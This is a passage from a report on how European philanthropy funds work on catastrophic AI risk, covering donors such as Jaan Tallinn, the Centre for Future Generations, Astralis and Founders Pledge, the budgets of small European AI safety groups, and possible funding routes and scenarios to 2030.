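CFG's other work includes an Enforcement Tracker, which documents how the EU applies the AI Act and its other digital laws. In June 2025 the AI team published five scenarios of how advanced AI could change society, and the European Commission later drew on some of the team's thinking about jobs. The biotechnology team pressed for safeguards against engineered pathogens in the EU's planned Biotech Act. CFG also works on brain-computer technology and on ways to cool the planet. Because it does not publish a budget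 for each programme, the share of its spending that goes to catastrophic AI risk is unknown.

CFG's official accounts show that it has grown fast (Centre for Future Generations, 2024, for the first two years; Centre for Future Generations, *Standard form publication requirement*, for 2025).

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | +€0.70 million |
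| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | −€1.07 million |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | −€1.71 million |

Income and spending for 2025 are slightly higher in the annual report, but the deficit is almost the same. CFG says it planned to use its reserve in this way so that it could expand before new income was certain. The reserve fell from about €2.8 million at the end of 2024 to €465,000 at the end of 2025, which is less than four weeks of spending. The accounts do not explain why the reserve fell by about €650,000 more than the deficit.

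The five years of seed funding may have ended in early 2026, counting from the launch in March 2021, or may end in early 2027, counting from March 2022, when CFG started work. If Dreamery paid €2 million in 2025 and then stops, CFG will need about €3.7 million a year in new income to keep spending at the 2025 level, because it can't run another €1.7 million deficit. Schuurman, who still chairs the board, could decide to continue the funding.

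CFG has already found other donors, but many are not European. They include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the American branch of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. ARIA, a British government research agency, pays for a project on climate interventions. In 2023 CFG ruled out government grants altogether, but it now accepts them as long as governments are not its main source of money. It wants no single donor to provide most of its income, though it expects this to take time.

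### Astralis and FROS

In Sweden, Vilhelm Skoglund runs a family office, is president of the Astralis Foundation in Stockholm and chairs the board of the FROS Foundation. Foresight Institute's *Vilhelm Skoglund* describes Astralis's purpose as the "secure and beneficial development of artificial intelligence". Skoglund oversees FROS's strategy for global health, AI and support for talented people around the world, as well as the investment of its endowment.

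The donor adviser Longview has the same biography on its website (Longview Philanthropy's *Vilhelm Skoglund*). Neither version names the family whose office he runs or explains where the two foundations' money came from. The money could all come from one fortune, but the shared leadership does not prove that.

Astralis reportedly gives about $25 million a year and offers recipients advice and contacts as well as money. If that figure is right, it gives more in a year than the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020, and about 12 times what charities in continental Europe were due to receive from Tallinn's 2025 round. Astralis may therefore be one of the largest European donors to this work, though few people outside the field have heard of it. It is unclear how much of the money stays in Europe.

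Astralis does not accept applications, so a researcher in Lyon or Leipzig has to know someone who knows its staff to be considered. Invitation-only grants at older foundations cause the same problem, but Astralis has a smaller circle of contacts. However, its small staff spends no time rejecting hundreds of proposals, and can approach someone who has not yet thought of starting an organisation.

### Founders Pledge

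Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London, asks entrepreneurs to promise to donate part of what they personally earn from selling their company. The money therefore arrives only if the company succeeds, often years after the promise. Members can choose the recipients, with advice from the charity's researchers, or give to one of its funds.

Founders Pledge has moved more than $323 million to charities in ten years, an average of about $32 million a year. The five frontier-AI grants it announced for the first half of 2026 came to $1.16 million. At that pace, frontier AI would receive about 7% of its average yearly giving. The true share could be higher, because members may also support AI safety groups directly, and grants on pandemics sometimes also reduce AI risk. Even so, climate, health and poverty probably receive far more of the members' money.

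The second-largest of the five grants, after the one to FAR.AI, was $301,600 for Future Matters in Berlin, which organises regular exchanges among roughly 130 groups that work on AI policy and biosecurity. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, dozens of these groups worked out their responses separately, and some of their public messages contradicted one another. Better coordination would save time, but disagreement is useful in a young field. If the groups start to sound alike, that will not reassure outsiders who already suspect that a few donors control the debate.

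The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for opinion polls and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge sees political support for these institutions weakening. The smallest grant, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results. Researchers often do not record the conditions under which they test a model, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. The coalition has developed a common format, which the US government's testing centre has adopted.

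These grants overlap with Tallinn's. His 2025 round included recommended grants of $919,000 to FAR.AI and $565,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the latter through Founders Pledge's American charity.

### Why other founders choose differently

Most rich Europeans with an interest in AI spend their money on its benefits. The Swedish entrepreneur Niklas Adalberth co-founded the payments company Klarna and later set up Norrsken, which has committed €300 million to start-ups that use "AI for good". The French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and two other backers put up nearly €300 million in 2023 for Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris that develops AI models and publishes them openly. Each commitment is about nine times as large as Tallinn's 2025 round, assuming one euro is worth roughly one dollar.

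Part of the difference is that Norrsken's €300 million is for investments. A successful start-up can pay the money back, and a company that uses AI to detect cancer can count the patients it has helped. A test that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely has no customers and no visible beneficiaries. The two kinds of giving can coexist, though. In January 2026 CFG moved its Brussels office into Norrsken House, a shared building for people who work on social problems.

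Technical knowledge does not distinguish founders who fund AI safety from those who don't very well. Tallinn and Schuurman both come from software, but so do many founders who fund AI start-ups. Not answering to a board helps explain why founders act sooner than Stiftung Mercator or the Robert Bosch Stiftung, but not what they choose to fund, since a founder who needs nobody's consent can move just as quickly into medical AI as into AI safety.

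Contact with effective altruism, or with the circles around it, fits the cases better. Tallinn read Yudkowsky long before most people had heard of AI safety, Skoglund has ties to Longview, and Founders Pledge compares causes by the good that each extra dollar might do. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss funder that helped start the Cooperative AI Foundation, comes from the same circles. The link is less obvious for Schuurman, given his climate and party donations, but CFG's 2023 plan called the centre "cause-neutral" and said it chose the most pressing and underserved problems, which is how effective altruists talk about priorities.

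Advisers probably matter too, because a rich founder who becomes worried about AI still has to find people to fund. Longview, Founders Pledge or Tallinn's evaluators can supply a list, which few general wealth advisers could do. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to seek out such advisers, and there are too few known donors to separate the effect of the advice from that of prior conviction.

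### Disclosure, conflicts of interest and dependence

These donors differ greatly in how much they disclose. Tallinn's fund publishes the amount of nearly every grant in its rounds and the names of most evaluators, though three of the 12 evaluators in 2025 chose to remain anonymous. CFG names its donors but not how much each gives. Astralis and FROS disclose the least. Because Astralis may be the largest funder on the continent, any estimate of Europe's total spending on catastrophic-risk work is very uncertain.

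Some donors have good reasons for privacy, such as avoiding too many requests or protecting their families, but those reasons are weaker when the grants are meant to influence laws. Oxfam Novib's *Rijker dan ooit machtiger dan ooit* (2026) argues that very rich people and large companies in the Netherlands buy political influence on a scale far beyond the reach of ordinary citizens. Schuurman's giving raises this concern because his foundation has supported political parties and his think tank, CFG, advises lawmakers. CFG discloses both facts on the same web page and refuses money from parties. There is no sign that it favours the parties he supports, but critics would be right to watch for it.

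Tallinn has a more direct conflict of interest, because he invests in AI companies and also funds efforts to make them safe. According to Longterm Wiki, he led Anthropic's first large financing round, which raised $124 million. Fortune (2020) reported that he had also donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty AI, a London company in which his investment firm held just under 9% of the shares. Even if every donated dollar had raised the company's value by a dollar, his firm's stake would have gained less than $70,000, so profit is an unlikely motive for that gift.

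The Anthropic investment is harder to dismiss because the company's value has risen enormously. Tallinn's recent grants do not suggest that he is protecting it. The 2025 round included recommended grants of $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which monitors the safety practices of AI companies. If either group succeeded, his shares could lose value. But even a selfless donor would not remove another problem. When fortunes made in AI fund AI safety groups, the groups' income grows with the success of the companies they monitor, and they may find it hard to recommend a policy that would end both.

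The *AI Safety Fund*, worth more than $10 million, has a clearer conflict of interest. Its donors include Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed it directly since 2025. The European AI & Society Fund's distrust of technology wealth has a stronger basis here than with a donor like Schuurman, whose known fortune comes from ordinary business software.

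Dependence on one person is the most practical of these worries. A founder can change his mind, lose money or die, and may leave no lasting endowment like the Robert Bosch Stiftung's. CFG, which had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025 and hardly any reserve left, shows how quickly the problem can arise. But a board can also end a programme, as the Volkswagen Foundation did with its grants on AI and society. Many groups would also not exist if they had waited for established foundations.

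Tallinn has tried to reduce dependence on his money. Besides the matching pledges, his fund publishes *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists the sums its evaluators would have recommended if he had provided more money. Other donors can use it as a free shortlist, although it reflects the judgement of the same 12 people. Some recipients already need a second donor to receive their full grants. ACS Research can collect $306,000 of its $706,000 only if it raises money elsewhere, and SaferAI needs outside donors for $111,000 of its $311,000.

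## What a European funding base would need

European groups that work on catastrophic AI risk are so small that a few foundations could pay for much of their work. Excluding the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), six of the groups on the continent together probably spend between €2 million and €5 million a year. It would be harder to find donors who give every year and do not all depend on the same fortunes.

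### What six groups cost

KIRA, a Berlin think tank that advises German politicians on advanced AI, has the clearest accounts. The Bundestag's lobby register shows that it received €170,001 to €180,000 in donations in 2025 and no public grants above €10,000. About two thirds of the donations came from the GTR Foundation. Another €10,001 to €20,000 came from the "Mercator Stiftung", which could be the German foundation or its Swiss sister. Both are established foundations, and KIRA is concerned with frontier AI. The gift was at most 12% of KIRA's donations, but it is a clearer exception to the usual pattern than the Carl Zeiss Stiftung's grant to interface.

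COAI Research, a non-profit in Nuremberg, studies how to align AI with human aims and how to test its safety. It wants to raise €210,000 in 2026, with €90,000 for each of two doctoral posts and €30,000 for running costs, according to its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development*.

Neither of the two French groups gives a yearly budget in its appeals for money. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps write technical standards. On its profile on Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, it mentions several donors from the AI safety field but says it cannot publish a full list. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris teaches AI safety at the École normale supérieure. When it launched, CeSIA said it had also started a series of training camps that others have repeated around the world. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*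 asked for up to $400,000 to promote an international agreement on what AI must never do.

In Switzerland, the Simon Institute teaches diplomats about frontier AI and studies how countries could govern it together, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a two-year grant of $1,461,194 to the institute. Pour Demain, another Swiss think tank, develops recommendations on AI policy, according to *David Marti*, the OECD's profile of Pour Demain's AI programme manager.

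| Group | Best available figure | Known donors | Rough yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA, Berlin | €170,001–180,000 in donations (2025) | GTR Foundation, Reinhard Wiesemann, "Mercator Stiftung" | €0.2 million |
| COAI Research, Nuremberg | €210,000 target (2026) | Unknown | €0.1–0.2 million |
| SaferAI, France | $311,000 recommended by Jaan Tallinn's fund (2025) | Tallinn; full list not disclosed | €0.5–1.5 million |
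| CeSIA, Paris | $400,000 sought for one project (2026) | Unknown | €0.4–1.0 million |
| Simon Institute, Geneva | About $730,000 a year from one grant | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn | €0.7–1.5 million |
| Pour Demain, Switzerland | Unknown | Unknown | €0.2–0.6 million |
| Total | | | €2.1–5.0 million |

The last column is partly guesswork. For SaferAI and CeSIA, the lower figure assumes €80,000 a year for each person named as leading their work. The upper figures allow for other staff and donors, and the range for Pour Demain is a guess. The column treats one dollar as one euro. The midpoint is about €3.5 million, and it would change most if SaferAI or the Simon Institute published a budget. The total leaves out several groups, including ACS Research in Prague and Future Matters in Berlin. It also leaves out CFG, which probably spends more than all six groups in the table together, though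 on several technologies.

These sums are small even for think tanks. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum 2026), a study for the French government's strategy office, puts the yearly budget of the economic think tank Bruegel at €7.8 million and the European Policy Centre's at €5.7 million. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to a single American research group, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That is at least four times what the six European groups spend in a year, though the grant may have to last several years. The six groups' estimated spending equals about 0.3% of the CHF 1.19 billion that members of the Swiss foundation association SwissFoundations reported paying out in 2024.

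### How much more they could use

The groups' own appeals are the best guide to what they lack. In early 2025, SaferAI's leaders thought they could use at least €2 million more. CeSIA wanted $400,000 and COAI €210,000. A new Brussels group, Law for AI Safety, is asking for up to €20,000. These sums total about €2.6 million, roughly three quarters of what the European AI & Society Fund awarded in new grants in 2024. If European foundations paid all of it, they would supply around two fifths of the groups' enlarged budgets.

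This figure is also rough. Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need, the appeals were made at different times, and other donors may have already funded some of them. On the other hand, CFG alone may need €3.7 million a year in new income if its founder's support ends.

Handing over all the money at once would also be unwise. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and had a budget to give away on Manifund, decided to give most of what remained to SaferAI. He praised its expertise and contacts, but warned that its leaders were inexperienced and that fast growth on several projects would strain them. He was confident about giving it the next $300,000, but not the next €2 million. A foundation could promise a moderate sum for several years and increase it as the organisation grows.

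A first grant could be small. COAI's target equals about 1.2% of the €17 million that the Robert Bosch Stiftung announced in 2026 for the use of digital technologies such as AI. If the €90,000 for each post covers only one year, two three-year doctorates and running costs would come to €630,000. That is still less than 4% of the €17 million, though the foundation would have to spread it over three annual budgets.

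But about 80 organisations of COAI's size could make the same argument, and Bosch cannot fund them all. Much of the €17 million may also already be committed to existing projects. Cost is a poor reason to refuse such a small grant, but Bosch would still need someone to judge whether COAI's research is good.

### A new grant line at an existing foundation

The quickest route is for a foundation to make one grant within an existing programme. The American Packard Foundation did this for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 as a "special initiative" and $150,000 in 2026 under a programme on democracy, rights and governance.

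Packard's move from a special initiative to its regular democracy programme matters more than the smaller amount of money. A special initiative often depends on one leader's interest, whereas a regular programme has its own staff and budget. Many European foundations also have a democracy programme and could fund this work through it. But each of Packard's grants lasts only 12 months, which is too short for a research group to hire a doctoral student.

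KIRA's gift from Mercator could be a similar first step. If a foundation gave KIRA €100,000 a year instead of €10,000 to €20,000, the group's income would rise by about half. But the groups would need 26 such grants to raise €2.6 million, each with its own application, board and report. An operating foundation such as the Bertelsmann Stiftung could not make such grants.

### A pooled fund

If 26 foundations each gave €100,000 a year to a pooled fund instead, the groups could apply once. A team of three, at €90,000 each, would cost about 10% of the €2.6 million, slightly more than the estimate for Civitates. The Network of European Foundations already hosts several such funds, so the founders would not need to create a new legal body. Recruiting donors would be the slow part. The European AI & Society Fund has taken six years to reach 18 partners, even though many foundations already liked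 its subject.

Catastrophic-risk donors could try to work through the European AI & Society Fund. It has staff, experience and the trust of its partners, and in 2025 it gave grantees flexible and rapid-response money so that they could work together, according to its annual report. A donor could offer to pay for a programme on the AI Act's rules for frontier models. This would suit the fund, which already supports enforcement of the Act, and would not require it to accept that extinction is a serious possibility.

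Tests of whether AI models can help people make bioweapons, or research on losing control of AI, would be harder to include, given the fund's strategy and its staff's expertise. Some grantees might also object if money from technology fortunes entered the fund under a new name. A separate fund would avoid these disputes but lose the chance to bring the two camps into regular contact.

A donor who doesn't want to wait can give through an existing fund, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which already supports CFG. Such a fund has the technical advisers that a European newcomer lacks, but it would not give grantees a recognisably European donor.

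There is some interest in bringing European funders together. In spring 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, which organises international meetings on global problems, and CeSIA sent research funders a questionnaire, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026). It presents the problem in terms of cyberattacks and cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach. A foundation's board may find it easier to act on such a loss than on a small chance of extinction. But a fund that begins with cybersecurity may stay focused on it, since banks and software companies also want that research and can help pay for it.

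### Small donors

Effektiv Spenden in Germany, Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands and Ge Effektivt in Sweden collect donations from the public and pass them on to charities they consider especially effective. They can give without a foundation board's approval. Raising €2.6 million a year would take about 4,300 donors giving €50 a month each.

A national platform can also make giving across borders more tax-efficient by accepting a deductible gift at home and, where the law permits, sending the money on. COAI's donors can deduct their gifts in Germany, but donors in other EU countries are less certain to get a deduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2009 that gifts to charities elsewhere in the EU should receive equal tax treatment, but *Unlocking the Potential of EU-Philanthropy Collaboration in Horizon Europe* (Renda, Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2025) reports that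 paperwork and uncertainty remain.

Online appeals for individual projects have had mixed results. One CeSIA project had already raised $150,000 by the time it appeared on Manifund. CeSIA's later red-lines appeal had raised nothing towards its $150,000 minimum in December 2025, with a month left, even though 12 Nobel laureates had signed the call it wanted to promote. One would-be donor complained on Manifund that the minimum was high, the deadline was short and few people had seen the appeal. People who give €50 can do little for a project that receives nothing unless it raises $150,000.

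Smaller projects suit this kind of money better. Law for AI Safety wants to use freedom-of-information laws to find out what EU governments know about catastrophic AI risk and how they are preparing for it. In its appeal on Manifund, the group estimates that €10,000 would cover four to six countries and €20,000 would cover eight to ten. It had raised no outside money in the previous 12 months, so even a modest grant through the platform could start its work. But small donors often give in response to news, and a think tank that relied on them would have to cut staff whenever the public lost interest.

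### Co-funding with the EU

The EU could match the money that foundations give. Renda and colleagues, at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, propose two changes to the EU research programme that begins in 2028. The first is an article in the programme's founding law that would expressly allow the European Commission to form funding partnerships with foundations. The second is a special fund that would match foundations' contributions one to one or two to one. At one to one, foundations would need to contribute only €1.3 million for a total of €2.6 million. Renda and colleagues name AI as a possible subject for joint projects, alongside mental health, women's health, climate and public digital infrastructure.

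Foundations have partnered with the EU before. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, the King Baudouin Foundation and Genio, an Irish body, shared the cost of the European Social Catalyst Fund with the EU in 2020 and 2021. The Gates Foundation committed €54 million to an EU investment fund for health diagnostics in Africa. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, helped write a call for research on mental health through a medical research partnership between the EU and industry. These projects were in health and social services, where foundations have long experience.

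A European partnership for supercomputers reportedly received €18.4 million of the €420 million in contributions it was seeking, or about 4%. Foundations that pay into the EU budget lose control of how the Commission spends their money. The timetables also clash, since a foundation can sometimes decide within weeks while an EU call takes months or years to prepare. The Italian foundation Compagnia di San Paolo can spend only in and around Turin, which is hard to combine with a Europe-wide competition.

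A foundation without technical staff could rely on the EU's scientific reviews to choose proposals on testing frontier models. The EU awards a "Seal of Excellence" to some research proposals that score well but miss out on funding, and Compagnia di San Paolo uses the seal to pick projects in its own region. A foundation that did the same for AI safety would have to accept the EU's idea of excellence, however, and one foundation told Renda and colleagues that philanthropy would not be satisfied with merely funding what the EU had left over.

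The study draws on only five interviews with foundations, and the Wellcome Trust, which already works with the EU, paid for it. Even if the Commission adopts all the study's proposals, money is unlikely to flow before 2028. Such a research programme might support the research that COAI and SaferAI do, but it would be a poor fit for lobbying, on which KIRA spends much of its money.

### Pressures from outside

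American foundations have become less reliable funders of European policy work. Open Society, the network George Soros founded, planned to cut its spending in Europe and Central Asia from $209 million in 2022 to $83 million in 2024, according to Blum. Groups that lost US government aid have turned to the European Commission, which has made EU grants harder to win. Few of the departing donors funded work on catastrophic risk, so that work loses little money directly. It could lose more indirectly, because human rights and climate groups will ask European foundations to replace the missing money before those foundations consider a new subject.

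The retreat also gives European foundations a reason to step in. Blum estimates that Google gives about €1 million a year to 21 Brussels think tanks, more than any other private company, and warns that weaker finances make them easier to influence. Google also builds frontier AI, so foundations worried about corporate power have a further reason to pay for independent research on the technology.

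Blum also describes how a think tank can protect itself. Bruegel has about 60 funders and gets 70% of its budget from members who pay a fixed fee and do not choose the projects. CFG, with three funders of the same type, is near the bottom of Blum's ranking by funding diversity. A catastrophic-risk group could offer foundations a similar membership at, say, €25,000 a year. Ten members would more than double KIRA's income, and the group could survive losing any one of them.

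New American wealth could make all these efforts less necessary. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press. In February, when the company was worth $380 billion, Longterm Wiki estimated that effective altruists' holdings in it would provide $27 billion to $76 billion for philanthropy, after adjusting for risk. If the owners spent 1% of the lower figure on AI safety each year, and 6% of that spending went to continental Europe, as in Tallinn's 2025 round, European groups would receive about $16 million a year, more than four times what the six spend now.

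The real amount could be far higher or close to zero, because the share price may change and owners may keep their shares or support other causes. But a large amount of Anthropic money would make independent donors more valuable. SaferAI rates Anthropic and its competitors, and readers would trust a good rating for Anthropic less if the company's staff had paid for it. A European grant of €200,000 could then matter more for the rating's credibility than for SaferAI's budget. A foundation's board might instead decide that a field with rich American backers doesn't need its help.

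Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety institute, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The institute has started in Berlin with capacity from two existing agencies, but its permanent legal form and exact remit are still undecided. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Even the lower figure is at least 12 times what the six groups spend together, so philanthropy would not need to pay for routine testing of models in Germany.

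But an institute of that size would compete with small groups for the same few specialists, and those groups could lose staff to it if the government lets it pay more than normal public salaries, as Pralle and colleagues suggest. Foundations could respond by training more people. They could also pay for work that a government body may avoid, such as criticism of the government's own use of AI. The proposals would have the institute study biological weapons and loss of control, but the Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. If the institute works only on cybersecurity, foundations will still have large gaps to fill.

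The German AI security institute could influence foundations most by making the subject respectable. It could give their boards an official assessment of frontier AI, as the IPCC did for climate change. It may also show what a small policy grant can achieve. In March 2025 Fox and Leicht called for such an institute on behalf of KIRA in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, and KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and several ministries. The institute's proposed budget is more than 300 times KIRA's income. However, it is unclear how much KIRA contributed, because Germany had already endorsed the idea of such institutes in Seoul in 2024 and other groups also lobbied for one.

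The Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that helped to build the field, ceased operations in 2025. It had housed the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk. That group moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to the Center's *Transparency*, so the closure did not end its research. But the field cannot count on its older supporters. The Center had to cut its 2023 budget sharply because it was short of money. Its current donors include Community Foundation Ireland, though that foundation may be passing on a private donor's gift.

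### Three scenarios to 2030

In the slowest scenario, five or six established foundations each give €50,000 to €100,000 a year by 2030, mostly for AI Act enforcement, cybersecurity and protection against pathogens. The total of €250,000 to €600,000 a year would sustain one or two small groups. KIRA's next annual entry in the lobby register, probably in mid-2027, may show whether Mercator has repeated or increased its gift. Another sign of interest from foundations would be a grant from Bosch, after its year of focusing on AI ends, to a group that tests frontier models.

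In a faster scenario, a European pooled fund would be giving out €2 million to €3 million a year by 2030. For that to happen, three or four foundations would probably have to announce the first money and hire a director by the end of 2027. A serious AI incident with victims in Europe could speed this up, as earlier emergencies did for other causes. If the text of the EU's next research programme contains the article on partnerships with foundations, a fund could start to seek matching money in 2028.

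In the last scenario, American donors pay for most of the growth. The European groups might spend €10 million or more a year by 2030, with 80% or 90% of it from the United States. The early signs would be large grants from Anthropic's shareholders to groups in Paris, Geneva and Berlin, perhaps from 2027. European foundations might then stay away because the field seemed well funded, or contribute small amounts to keep it independent.

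Growth led by American donors, with a few small European grants, seems the most likely outcome. These donors already know the field and can decide quickly, while most European foundations would have to start from nothing. A large pooled fund seems the least likely of the three, given how slowly foundations joined the European AI & Society Fund. If American donors do lead, total budgets will be a poor measure of Europe's progress, because they could triple while the share of income from donors with no stake in an AI company falls.
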